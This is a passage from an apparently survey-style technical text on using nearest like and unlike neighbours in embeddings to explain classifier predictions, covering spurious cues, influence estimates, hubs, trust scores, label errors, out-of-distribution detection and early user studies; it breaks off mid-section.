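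Now compare two networks, leaving out normalisation for the moment. The first has a layer that multiplies greenness by 0.1 and curl by 2. The second has a layer that multiplies greenness by 2 and curl by 0.1. The Euclidean distances from the query are:

| Where the search runs | Goat on grass, straight horns | Goat on rock, curled horns |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| First network's layer | 0.80 | 0.21 |
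| Second network's layer | 0.20 | 1.40 |

The first network's layer has almost discarded the background, so its nearest unlike neighbour is the goat on rock. The second network's nearest unlike neighbour is the goat on grass, and someone who sees it might correctly suspect that this network relies on grass to recognise sheep. But one neighbour is weak evidence, because the same goat is also the nearest when distance is measured on the input features. A better test is to replace the grass in the query with rock and run the classifier again, which requires making an artificial case.

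The distance itself can give exact information at the last layer before the output. In most classifiers, the output layer computes each class's score by multiplying the embedding by a set of weights. With two classes, let $m$ be the predicted class's lead over the other class, and let $w$ be the difference between the two sets of weights. A case at Euclidean distance $d$ from the query, before normalisation, then has a lead of at least

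$$m-\lVert w\rVert\, d$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$. If $m$ is 3 and $\lVert w\rVert$ is 2, the network must give every case closer than 1.5 the same predicted label as the query. A neighbour at distance 1 with a different recorded label is therefore one that the network gets wrong, unless the recorded label is itself a mistake. Retraining the output layer could separate the two, but if their embeddings were identical, no later layer could.

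### What a surprising neighbour can reveal

Rajani and colleagues studied natural language inference, a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They fine-tuned two existing language models, BERT and RoBERTa, by training them further on this task. One training set contained only 1,666 sentence pairs.

In one test pair, the first sentence describes a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second states that a man's feet are not touching the ground. The correct label is "entailment", but BERT predicted "contradiction". The four closest training pairs were about boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle, a dog walker and a runner. They had little to do with jumping, but all four mentioned colours and were labelled "contradiction". Rajani and colleagues then used LIME, a method that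 perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, and found that the colour words had strongly influenced BERT's prediction.

These four pairs have the label that BERT predicted, so they are nearest like neighbours. They contrast only with the correct label, which nobody would know for a new query. A search limited to contrastive training examples would have skipped all four, and the pattern might have gone unnoticed. Like neighbours can be more useful than contrasting ones for exposing a spurious cue, which is a feature that goes with a label in the training data without being a reason for it.

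A second training set added counterfactuals written by people instead of a search program. Crowdworkers had edited pairs as little as possible to change the correct label. After training on this set, BERT classified the jumping pair correctly, but it seemed to have learned a new cue. Its prediction for another test pair changed from the correct "neutral" to "contradiction", and the four nearest training pairs all had "not" in the second sentence. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs with a negation was also 10% lower than before the additions.

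The accuracy figure is better evidence for the new cue than the neighbours are. The jumping pair's new neighbours also contained "not" or "isn't", and all four had the label "entailment", so the word alone did not determine the prediction. Four neighbours can suggest that a network relies on a word, but testing this requires counting errors or changing the word.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, planted cues deliberately. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. In a set of online comments, they made every comment containing "people" toxic. They then looked up the words closest to each planted word in RoBERTa's last layer, before and after fine-tuning:

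| Word | Some of the closest words before | Some of the closest words after |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book | store, material, library | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| people | women, person, citizens | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy |

To measure how much a word's neighbours shifted during fine-tuning, Chew and colleagues gave its 100 closest words from before and after to a reference classifier trained on unselected data, and averaged the change in predicted probability. The score for "movie", which they had tied to a label by selecting the training reviews, was 67.4, compared with 0.09 when RoBERTa was fine-tuned on unselected reviews. The score for "film", which they had not tied to a label, was 0.03 in both cases. When they penalised changes to the embeddings during fine-tuning, the score for "movie" fell to 2.28.

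This is clear evidence that neighbours can reveal a known cue. The cues were extreme, although Chew and colleagues report that the main findings also hold for weaker ones. However, the neighbours in their study were single words, and comparing them with those from the network before fine-tuning made the change obvious. Someone who looks up one query in one finished network has no such baseline.

A surprising neighbour does not always indicate a fault. Schoenegger and Roth found that refusals of unsafe requests were close to examples in which the assistant states its knowledge cut-off date. The subjects are unrelated, but both kinds of example teach behaviour other than solving a task. The same grouping appeared in a separate embedding model that they had not fine-tuned on these data, so it may reflect a similarity between the texts more than anything peculiar to the fine-tuned network.

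Neighbours from several other classes can also mean that a layer has not yet separated the classes. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier with 20 convolutional layers, on small photographs. For a picture of a car, the search at layer 15 returned images of several classes, and nearest-neighbour classification was much less accurate there than at layers 16 and 19.

### Whether the retrieved case shaped the prediction

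Two cases can have similar embeddings without one having affected the prediction for the other. To find out whether a training case affected a prediction, one would have to retrain the network without that case and see whether the prediction changed.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) shows why similarity and influence can differ. It expresses common estimates of a training case's influence on a query as a product of three factors, one for the similarity of the two cases and one for the loss on each. With the usual training loss, the training case's loss factor depends on how far the network's probabilities are from the recorded label. Suppose two training cases are equally similar to the query, and the network gives their recorded labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60. The errors are 0.01 and 0.40, so the second case has 40 times the estimated influence of the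 first, although a nearest-neighbour search would rank them equally.

A contrastive training example usually trained the network to give cases like the query the other label, so it worked against the prediction. For a CIFAR-10 photograph in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), two influence measures counted training images of dogs as helpful and images of horses as harmful, a distinction that Euclidean distance does not make. Saying that a contrastive training example caused the prediction would therefore be misleading, though it may have helped determine where the boundary lies.

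Rajani and colleagues deleted the 10% of training pairs that their search retrieved most often as neighbours, then retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they deleted the same number of random pairs. They concluded that a prediction for a specific case is closely tied to its neighbours. However, they did not remove one query's neighbours and check that query's prediction, so the experiment supports a weaker claim, that frequently retrieved cases matter to the network's overall performance.

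*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test on language models. The test measures how well the sum of a method's scores for individual training cases correlates with a model's loss on a given text after training on a particular subset of the data. The paper's own method, also called STRIDE, learns small changes to a model's activations that imitate the effect of training on a subset. AirRep, introduced in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), is an embedding optimised for estimating influence.

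| Method | Pre-training | Fine-tuning, Alpaca data | Fine-tuning, FLAN data | Fine-tuning, SafeRLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Similarity in a general text embedding | 0.10–0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Word overlap | 0.08–0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| AirRep | 0.14–0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| STRIDE | 0.16–0.18 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

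Similarity of hidden states, the vectors inside the model, predicted almost nothing on two of the three fine-tuning datasets and did worse than word overlap on every dataset. Even the best methods have low correlations, so none reliably identifies the training examples responsible for a single output.

Dagli and colleagues also planted copies of mathematics problems in a training set. The AirRep search found the copy for 89.8% of the leaked problems the model had memorised and for 94.2% of those it had not. The search succeeded because the texts were identical, whether or not the model had learned from them.

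However, some evidence favours hidden-state similarity over influence estimates. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two language models and tested how often each method's top-ranked training examples belonged to the same class as the query. On a dataset of emotions, hidden-state similarity succeeded for 88.5% and 92.2% of queries, and the best influence estimates for 33.2% and 43.8%. When harmful examples made up 8% of the training data, similarity still traced harmful outputs to them at least 96% of the time.

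Li and colleagues assumed in these tests that the most influential examples belong to the query's own class. That is plausible, but an embedding that separates the classes will put cases of the same class close together whether or not any of them influenced the output. The tests show that hidden states are good for finding related examples, but they do not measure the influence of contrasting examples, which by definition belong to another class.

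*Datamodels* (2022) reports that averaging the distances over as many as 1,000 networks made no noticeable difference to how strongly removing the nearest cases affected predictions. This suggests that accidental features of a single network's embedding do not explain why similarity predicts influence badly.

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) describes a check that takes less compute than retraining. The check trains the model for one more step on the chosen examples and tests whether the original output becomes more likely than it does after a step on random ones. A good contrastive example should presumably make the output less likely. The check measures how the examples would affect the finished model, which may differ from the effect they had during training.

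### Letting the neighbours decide

Another response is to change the classifier so that the neighbours actually determine its output. Su, Li and Lease (2024), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a network as usual, remove its output layer, and classify each query by a majority vote of the $k$ training cases closest to it in the resulting embedding. They also tried decision trees and clusters in place of the vote.

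They tested the vote with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and natural language inference:

| Model | Toxic statements: original accuracy | Change with neighbours | Inference: original accuracy | Change with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 80.85% | +0.74% | 90.28% | +0.11% |
| DeBERTa | 82.77% | +0.96% | 91.75% | −0.77% |
| Flan-T5 | 81.38% | 0.00% | 90.85% | −0.62% |

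None of these changes in accuracy is statistically significant at the 5% level. With DeBERTa, however, the share of toxic statements that the classifier caught fell by 5.6%. The statements it flagged were more often toxic, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

Dong and colleagues' version, EBE-DNN, can use a vote among neighbours at any convolutional layer of ResNet18. On handwritten digits, it was more accurate than the original network at every layer except the first. On pictures of clothing, it was more accurate at layer 9 and deeper, and on colour photographs it was about as accurate at layers 16 and 19. Dong and colleagues compared all 20 layers on the test images, so the accuracy reported for the best layer is probably somewhat too high.

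Showing all $k$ voters fully accounts for the vote, but Su and colleagues stress that the explanation is faithful to the new classifier and not to the original network, which can classify a query differently. The list of voters also does not explain why they are close to the query in the embedding, which was produced by training on all the training cases.

In this scheme, a contrasting neighbour counts in the vote only if it is among the $k$ closest training cases. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the closest cases, in order, are labelled sheep, sheep, goat, sheep, sheep, goat, goat. The vote is four to one for "sheep". The nearest goat counts against that prediction, and the other two goats are not counted. If the five closest cases had all been sheep, the nearest unlike neighbour would have had no effect on the output.

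The neighbours can still show how secure the decision is. Deleting the two closest sheep moves the sixth and seventh cases up and changes the vote to three to two for "goat". Su and colleagues used this procedure to find sets of training cases whose removal changes a decision, which could help someone contest it. They found such a set for every query in both tasks, but the median number of deletions was 211 for toxic statements and 77.5 for inference, far too many for a person to read. They deleted only the stored cases and did not retrain the network, which had already learned from them.

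### Layer, distance and hubs

The neighbours depend on the embedding, so different layers can produce different explanations for the same prediction. For one picture of a blue car on a white background, Dong and colleagues found that the first layers returned images with similar colours and textures. The middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet, headlights and visible tyres. The deepest layers returned vehicles that sometimes looked quite unlike the query.

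A contrasting case from an early layer may have little in common with the query except its colours. Near the output, training has pushed the classes apart, so even the nearest case of another class may lack many visible similarities to the query. Rajani and colleagues chose the last layer because it gave the best results, while Dong and colleagues got their highest accuracy on digits and clothing from middle layers. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports a warning that last-layer features can be "too reductive" for estimating influence.

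The distance measure also affects which contrasting case counts as nearest. Take a query at (1, 1) in a two-dimensional embedding and two contrasting cases at (4, 4) and (1, 0). The second is closer in Euclidean distance, at 1 against 4.2. But cosine similarity, which compares only directions, ranks the first higher because it lies in the same direction as the query. The two measures give the same ranking if every vector is first scaled to length 1.

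Normalising each dimension can change the result too. In the sheep example, dividing each dimension by its standard deviation would cancel the layers' scaling, so both networks would return the same goat. In a large network, an important feature may still dominate the distance after normalisation because many dimensions respond to it. But normalisation can remove some of the information about the model that the search is meant to reveal.

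*NObSP* (2026) describes a search that compares only what matters for the prediction. It represents each case by a vector of contributions to the predicted class and compares these vectors by cosine similarity. Two cases are then close if the network forms its predictions for them in similar ways, even if their embeddings differ in ways the output layer ignores. This removes one source of irrelevant neighbours, but it still measures similarity rather than influence.

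Embeddings with many dimensions also tend to have hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. If every case in a dataset lists its 10 nearest neighbours, a case appears on 10 lists on average. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, call a case a hub if it appears on at least 100 lists.

Hubs can arise because distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. If a dataset has $d$ independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance between two random cases is about $\sqrt{2d}$, and the typical distance from a case to the centre of the data is about $\sqrt{d}$. For $d=300$, these are 24.5 and 17.3. Nielsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 distances between random cases and found none below 20. A case at the centre would therefore be the nearest neighbour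 of almost every other case, without closely resembling any of them.

Nielsen and colleagues found hubs, which are items that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, in five language models. The hubs that arise when a model predicts the next word are harmless, because they are common words and punctuation marks that are often the correct prediction. But misleading hubs generally appear when researchers compare the models' internal vectors by Euclidean distance, and cosine similarity carries the same risk. Nielsen and colleagues recommend searching for neighbours this way only with a method that reduces hubs. One such method, local scaling, adjusts the distance between two cases for how far each is from its own neighbours, which makes a hub seem farther away.

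If a training case is a hub, people with quite different queries see it as their contrastive example. Counting how often the search returns each training case is a simple check for hubs, but the count has to allow for class sizes. With 1,000 refused applicants and 20 approved ones, each approved applicant is the nearest contrast for 50 refused applicants on average, even without hubs.

### Very large and undisclosed training sets

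The training data of a large language model can contain trillions of words, too many to compare with each query one by one. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a searchable index for their model Steerling-8B. They split the training text into about 11 billion chunks and computed a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The index compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 and divides the vectors into groups, so a search scans only a few groups. It takes up 808 gigabytes on disk.

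The search can miss the true nearest neighbour. Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 chunks taken from the index itself, and the first ten results included the same chunk for 96.8% of them. Finding an exact copy is easier than finding the nearest neighbour of a new text, so the success rate in ordinary use may be lower.

The vectors come from a separate, smaller model that Madsen and colleagues used to label the text with concepts. The search therefore finds training texts that are close in that model's representation, but they may not be close in Steerling's. The index also retrieves similar texts rather than contrasting ones. A language model can produce any of thousands of next words, and its training text has no class labels, so someone searching for a contrast would first have to define the alternative, such as a refusal instead of an answer.

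If the developer keeps the training data private, outsiders cannot retrieve contrastive training examples, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. People who can run the model may still embed their own labelled cases. Su and colleagues did something close to this with four large language models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. They took embeddings from the models without fine-tuning them and used labelled examples from the two tasks to determine the output. The resulting system was far more accurate than the models' own answers, though the comparison looks uneven because the system had labelled examples to learn from. The neighbours in such a system explain its decisions and show which cases the model represents as similar, but they are not evidence about what the model learned from.

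Some providers disclose neither the training data nor the model's internal vectors. Users of such a model can still generate counterfactuals by changing a few words in a prompt and comparing the answers, but they cannot retrieve contrasting training examples.

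## What contrasting neighbours show about the data around a case

Anyone with the training data can also use a query's neighbours to learn about the data around it, regardless of how the classifier labels them. The nearest unlike neighbour alone gives little information about this. Together with the nearest like neighbour, it helps show whether the classes overlap near the query, one class clearly dominates, or there are too few cases to tell.

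### Reading the two distances

As before, let $a$ be the distance from the query to its nearest like neighbour and $b$ the distance to its nearest unlike neighbour. Suppose a typical customer in a bank's records is 0.2 away from the nearest other customer, and the classifier refuses four applicants:

| Pattern | Nearest refused customer, $a$ | Nearest approved customer, $b$ | $b/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
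| Overlapping classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Settled region | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Thin data | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Prediction against the data | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Where the classes overlap, the bank has approved some people much like the applicant and refused others. In the settled region, it refused the customers most similar to the applicant, and anyone it approved was very different from them. Where the data are thin, nobody in the records closely resembles the applicant, so neither neighbour is good evidence about them. In the last row, the classifier refused someone whose closest counterpart got the loan, so the refusal may be a mistake.

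The distance to the approved customer is the same in the settled region as in the thin data, and the ratio is the same in the thin data as in the overlap, so a reader needs both distances. They also need something to compare them with, such as the typical spacing of 0.2, because spacing depends on the number of cases and dimensions. Even then, two small distances can mean that the applicant is next to a sharp boundary between classes that don't overlap.

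### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use the ratio $b/a$, which they call the trust score, to judge how far to trust a prediction. To remove outliers from each class, they first find the distance from every training case to its tenth-nearest case with the same recorded label, then drop the chosen share of cases with the largest distances. They measure $a$ and $b$ from the query to the remaining cases.

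To test the trust score, they ranked test cases by it and checked how many of the highest-ranked predictions were right and how many of the lowest-ranked were wrong. They did the same with the classifier's own confidence, such as the probability a neural network gives to its chosen class. On five low-dimensional datasets, the trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than confidence did, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two closest classes, which ignores the prediction and so cannot show when the prediction goes against the data.

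The advantage over confidence shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Larger image datasets showed little or no improvement, and the result for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was essentially negative. Jiang and colleagues measured distance in layers near the networks' output, so the poor results are not due to comparing raw pixels.

The score also has a proven guarantee based on the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable label for a case. With enough data and reasonably well-behaved classes, a score well below 1 means the classifier disagrees with the best possible one, and a score well above 1 means it agrees. How far from 1 the score must be depends on a margin $\gamma$ that describes the data. For $\gamma=0.2$, the limits approach 0.8 and 1.25 as the dataset grows. A prediction that agrees can still be wrong, since even the best possible classifier makes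 mistakes where classes overlap.

### Nearest-neighbour errors and label noise

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. Nobody can observe it directly, but *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) relates it to the error rate of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which is measurable.

Suppose that among customers with a certain profile, the bank refused 90% and approved 10%. The best classifier always predicts a refusal for this profile and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest stored case. With unlimited data, that case has practically the same profile as the query, and its label is an independent draw from the same mixture. The two labels differ with probability

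$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9=0.18$$

In general, if the best classifier's error at some point is $r$, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error there is $2r(1-r)$. This expression grows more slowly as $r$ rises, so averaging over points with different mixtures cannot give more than the same expression applied to the average. With $R^*$ for the Bayes error and $R$ for the nearest-neighbour error with unlimited data, two-class problems satisfy

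$$R^*\;\le\; R\;\le\; 2R^*(1-R^*)$$

Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the data, but Devroye (1981) gave proofs without them in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*.

The inequality also implies that if 18% of cases have a nearest neighbour with a different label, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. With limited data, only the 18% limit is reliable, because neighbours are farther away and so disagree more often. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a term to the upper bound for finite samples to account for this.

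The same calculation gives an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. Suppose clerks record the wrong one of two labels at random for a share $\rho$ of customers, where $\rho$ is less than half. Even if the true classes do not overlap, neighbouring labels differ with probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$, which is 18% for $\rho=0.1$. Class overlap and the distance between neighbours can only increase the expected disagreement. A nearest-neighbour error of 18% therefore means that random mistakes affect at most about 10% of the labels.

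This is only an upper bound, since genuine overlap could account for all of the disagreement. It also applies only to random mistakes. If the clerks always mislabel the same kind of customer, neighbours will agree on the wrong label and the count won't include those mistakes.

### How a wrong label takes over explanations

In the one-feature loan example, the bank refused everyone up to a score of 0.55 and approved everyone from 0.61. Suppose a clerk mistakenly recorded one refused customer, with a score of 0.30, as approved. That customer would become the nearest unlike neighbour for every refused applicant below 0.455, the midpoint between 0.30 and 0.61, so this one error would affect most of the range of refused scores.

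An applicant with a score of 0.35 who is shown a mislabelled example would see someone who scored lower and apparently got the loan. The applicant might conclude that the bank had been unfair, or that a lower score helps. The error does the most harm in settled regions, where no correctly labelled contrasting example is close enough to be chosen instead. It also makes the distance to the nearest contrasting example too small, so a settled region looks like one where the outcomes overlap.

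Jiang and colleagues' outlier filter would often remove such a case. The customer at 0.30 has no other approvals nearby, so the distance to the tenth-nearest approval is large. The filter would probably keep a cluster of ten or more wrongly labelled cases.

Requiring both the recorded and the predicted label to differ also filters out the mislabelled customer if the classifier still refuses people at 0.30. But a classifier that has memorised the error may approve applicants in a small range around that score. The mislabelled customer then passes the check, and a generated counterfactual can fall in the same range. That counterfactual would count as justified under Laugel's test, because the classifier's prediction for the customer matches the recorded label.

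How often this happens depends on the number of wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets. A program flagged items whose labels did not fit a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged items had wrong labels by this standard.

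The last column of the table gives the chance that 100 cases include at least one error, if errors are spread evenly:

| Dataset | Contents | Label errors | Chance of an error among 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% | 42% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% | 67% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% | 74% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% | 79% |
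| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 95% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% | 98% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% | Over 99% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% | Over 99% |

If the 100 training cases closest to a query truly belong to its predicted class, any mislabelled case among them will be closer to the query than every genuine contrast. At ImageNet's error rate, at least one of the 100 would almost certainly be mislabelled if errors were spread evenly. But a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player", so errors concentrate where similar classes meet, and the risk in the middle of a class is probably lower. The error rates also come from test sets, and training sets may be better or worse. The true rates may be higher, because the workers checked only flagged items.

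Many of these errors have no simple correction. The workers agreed on a single different label for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet. In another 597 images, they saw both the labelled object and the one the program had suggested, so a contrast between those two labels shows only which object the labeller happened to pick.

### Using neighbours to find wrong labels

A case that is a misleading explanation for many queries is also easy to notice. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 sentence pairs they used to train BERT. They then ran BERT on separate pairs and found the training pair closest to each one in BERT's embedding. They flagged that training pair as possibly mislabelled if its recorded label differed from BERT's prediction for the separate pair. Each flagged pair is therefore a contrastive example and the closest training case to the query.

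The search flagged roughly 145 pairs, and 84% of them had a wrong label. It found about 120 of the 167 wrong labels, or 73%. The usual alternative, inspecting the training cases with the highest loss first, would have required checking about 65% of the training set, or over 1,000 pairs, to find as many.

Errors planted at random are probably easier to find than natural ones, which tend to involve cases that people also find confusing. When Rajani and colleagues applied the search to a dataset without planted errors, they found several real mistakes, but some of the flagged pairs had correct labels.

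### Outliers that appear in every explanation

Wrong labels cause similar trouble for methods that rank training cases by their estimated influence on a prediction. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "class outliers" for cases that are mislabelled or do not clearly belong to a class. These cases help determine the decision boundary, so they tend to appear as explanations for any query.

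Nematov and colleagues saw the effect in text messages labelled as spam or not spam. They tested whether similar messages received similar explanations. The correlation between the two similarities was −0.11 for TracIn, which adds up a case's effects at several stages of training, because quite different messages received the same examples. It was 0.79 for ordinary influence functions, which estimate influence on the finished model.

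An earlier remedy, RelatIF, penalises training cases with a high loss for every query. AIDE penalises an outlier only when it is unlike the query. It first keeps the cases with unusually strong influence, positive or negative, and then scores them by influence and by similarity to the query in an embedding, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. (A further term favours a varied selection.) Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1:

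| Training case | Influence | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier unlike the query | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary case like the query | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Outlier like the query | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

AIDE would show the outlier that resembles the query and leave out the other one. Both AIDE and RelatIF raised the correlation to 0.91.

To test whether AIDE keeps the useful outliers, Nematov and colleagues planted labelling rules with exceptions. For one rule, they added 110 French messages, 88 labelled as spam and 22 as not spam. The explanation of a French message classified as spam should include some of those 22 exceptions as evidence against the prediction. Across three such rules, exceptions made up 80–90% of the opposing examples from AIDE, 74–91% of those from ordinary influence functions, and only 10–25% of those from RelatIF. AIDE's advantage over ordinary influence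 functions was in the supporting examples, where 88–99% of AIDE's followed the rule, compared with 52–93% of those from influence functions.

An odd label can also reflect a convention among the labellers. One test photograph showed both a dog and a fish and had the label "fish", but the network predicted "dog". AIDE's opposing examples, all real training cases, suggested that the labellers had labelled pictures containing both animals as "fish". Deleting such examples as errors would have removed the evidence of that convention.

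### Choosing an explanation by the type of uncertainty

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that match the patterns of distance described earlier. Aleatoric uncertainty arises where similar cases have different outcomes, as in overlapping classes, and more cases of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when data are sparse, and more data can reduce it.

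Zhu and colleagues use the two kinds of uncertainty to decide which explanation to show. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system replaces the ordinary explanation with a message that the model lacks training. Otherwise, it shows a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a list of important features if it is low. The counterfactual is a real example, the nearest unlike neighbour.

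They tested the idea on ten small tabular datasets, with 100 random divisions of each into training and test cases. The classifier took a vote among the seven nearest training cases. If the proposal is sound, higher aleatoric uncertainty should go with a closer unlike neighbour, so the rank correlation between uncertainty and distance should be negative:

| How the aleatoric uncertainty was estimated | Correlation across the ten datasets |
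|---|---|
| From the seven nearest training cases | −0.89 to −0.45 |
| From distances to the centre of each class | −0.73 to −0.04 |
| From a random forest | −0.69 to +0.30 |

Much of the correlation in the first row follows from how the estimate is calculated, since an estimate based on the labels of the nearest cases rises when they include unlike cases. With the random forest's more independent estimate, the correlation was positive for two datasets and between −0.13 and 0 for four others.

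Zhu and colleagues treat a short distance as a sign that the explanation is robust and attainable. A closer example is easier to match, but they did not test whether it keeps its predicted label after retraining.

For feature lists, the researchers measured how much the list changed when the query changed slightly. As they had expected, lists were mostly less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the most epistemic uncertainty often made this pattern clearer. On the wine data, with aleatoric uncertainty estimated from the seven nearest cases, leaving them out changed the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability from −0.31 to 0.52.

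The evidence for withholding counterfactuals is weaker. It consists mainly of one handwritten digit, the test image with the highest epistemic uncertainty for a network trained on only 2,000 images. A reader could learn nothing useful from the digit's nearest unlike neighbour.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier has to choose one of its classes even for an input that belongs to none of them. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, detect such inputs by their distance from counterfactuals. For each class the network did not predict, they find a counterfactual in the embedding just before the output layer. They average the input's distances to these counterfactuals and divide the average by the input's distance from the mean of the training data. A low score marks the input as out-of-distribution.

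This is consistent with the thin-data pattern, in which both neighbours are far away, because earlier work had found that unfamiliar inputs tend to be both farther from the training data and closer to decision boundaries. The score uses the second tendency. With real training cases as the counterfactuals, the average score for a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 0.32 for familiar images and 0.19 for pictures of house numbers.

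Stoica and colleagues compared these real nearest unlike neighbours with hybrid counterfactuals from NICE. For each version, they set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. The table shows averages over four sets of unfamiliar images, and lower figures are better:

| Network trained on | Real neighbours | Hybrids | Best of eight earlier methods |
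|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.5% | 25.8% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.8% | 22.3% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 33.6% | Not tested | 35.0% |

Neither kind of counterfactual is consistently better. The hybrids were closer to the queries and did better on CIFAR-10, but the real neighbours did better on CIFAR-100, where both were far ahead of the earlier methods. Stoica and colleagues suggest that distances to more classes make the score more accurate. Their follow-up provides little support for this, since using only the 25 most probable other classes raised the figure for real neighbours just slightly, to 14.9%.

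The small lead on ImageNet-200 depends on one set of unfamiliar images, of which the detector accepted 1.6%. On the other three sets, it accepted an average of 44.2%, compared with 37.6% for the best earlier method.

Real neighbours can also help explain a warning. Stoica and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and showed it an 8, which it classified as a 3. In the embedding, the image was closer to some training 2s than to any 3, but it didn't look much like either. They also showed the network an oddly written 5, which it classified as a 0. Its nearest unlike neighbours were 5s, which it clearly resembled. In both cases the unlike neighbour was closer than the like one, and a person could tell a new kind of input from an unusual example of a known kind only by looking at the pictures. These are two selected examples, and Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have not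 measured how useful such explanations are in practice.

### What takes more than one neighbour

The distance to a single neighbour is a poor measure of how dense the data are. Even if cases are scattered at random with the same density everywhere, the volume of the ball that reaches from a query to its nearest neighbour varies by chance, and the middle 90% of values span a factor of about 58. For the tenth-nearest neighbour, the factor is about 3. Gemou and colleagues' measure of local support is less noisy because it uses the 20th-nearest example.

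The nearest unlike neighbour also cannot show the balance of classes around a query, because the search returns an unlike case however rare such cases are. A bank may have approved one of an applicant's 20 closest customers or nine of them, and the nearest approved customer could be the same distance away in both cases. Counting the labels of all 20 would show the difference. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) extends the idea of the trust score by taking several neighbours from every class and combining their similarities to the query with the classifier's output.

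Sampling bias is even harder to see in a single example. When a network classified a photograph of a fish as a dog, Nematov and colleagues noticed that people appeared in all the dog pictures that supported the prediction and in all the fish pictures that opposed it. Any one of these pictures would have looked unremarkable alone. They inferred that the training set had more pictures of people with dogs than of people with fish, and they found other photographs of people with fish that the network also classified as dogs. They did not report a count of the training pictures, though a count would have tested the inference directly.

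Some bias does not show in any neighbour, because the cases that would reveal it are missing. Suppose a bank has never advertised loans to people under 25, and its records contain no approved customer of that age. The nearest unlike neighbour of a refused 23-year-old will then always be older, which makes age look like a reason for the refusal. The full dataset would show the gap, but only someone who knew how the bank found its customers could explain it.

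## Experiments with people

Few researchers have tested whether examples help people's judgement, which requires showing people the examples and recording what they do with them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 36 reported any test with users, and about 7% compared competing methods. Most existing experiments compare real examples with other real examples, or generated ones with other generated ones.

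### Bird photographs and misplaced agreement

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked lay people to check the predictions of a classifier that recognises 200 species of bird. Each participant saw 30 photographs, one at a time, each with the predicted species and five training images, and accepted or rejected the prediction. For one group, all five images showed the predicted species. The other group saw "probable-class nearest neighbours", one image from each of the five species the classifier considered most probable, so four of the five were contrastive training examples.

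The photographs came from a pool of 300 that the classifier had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly, so someone who answered at random would be right about half the time.

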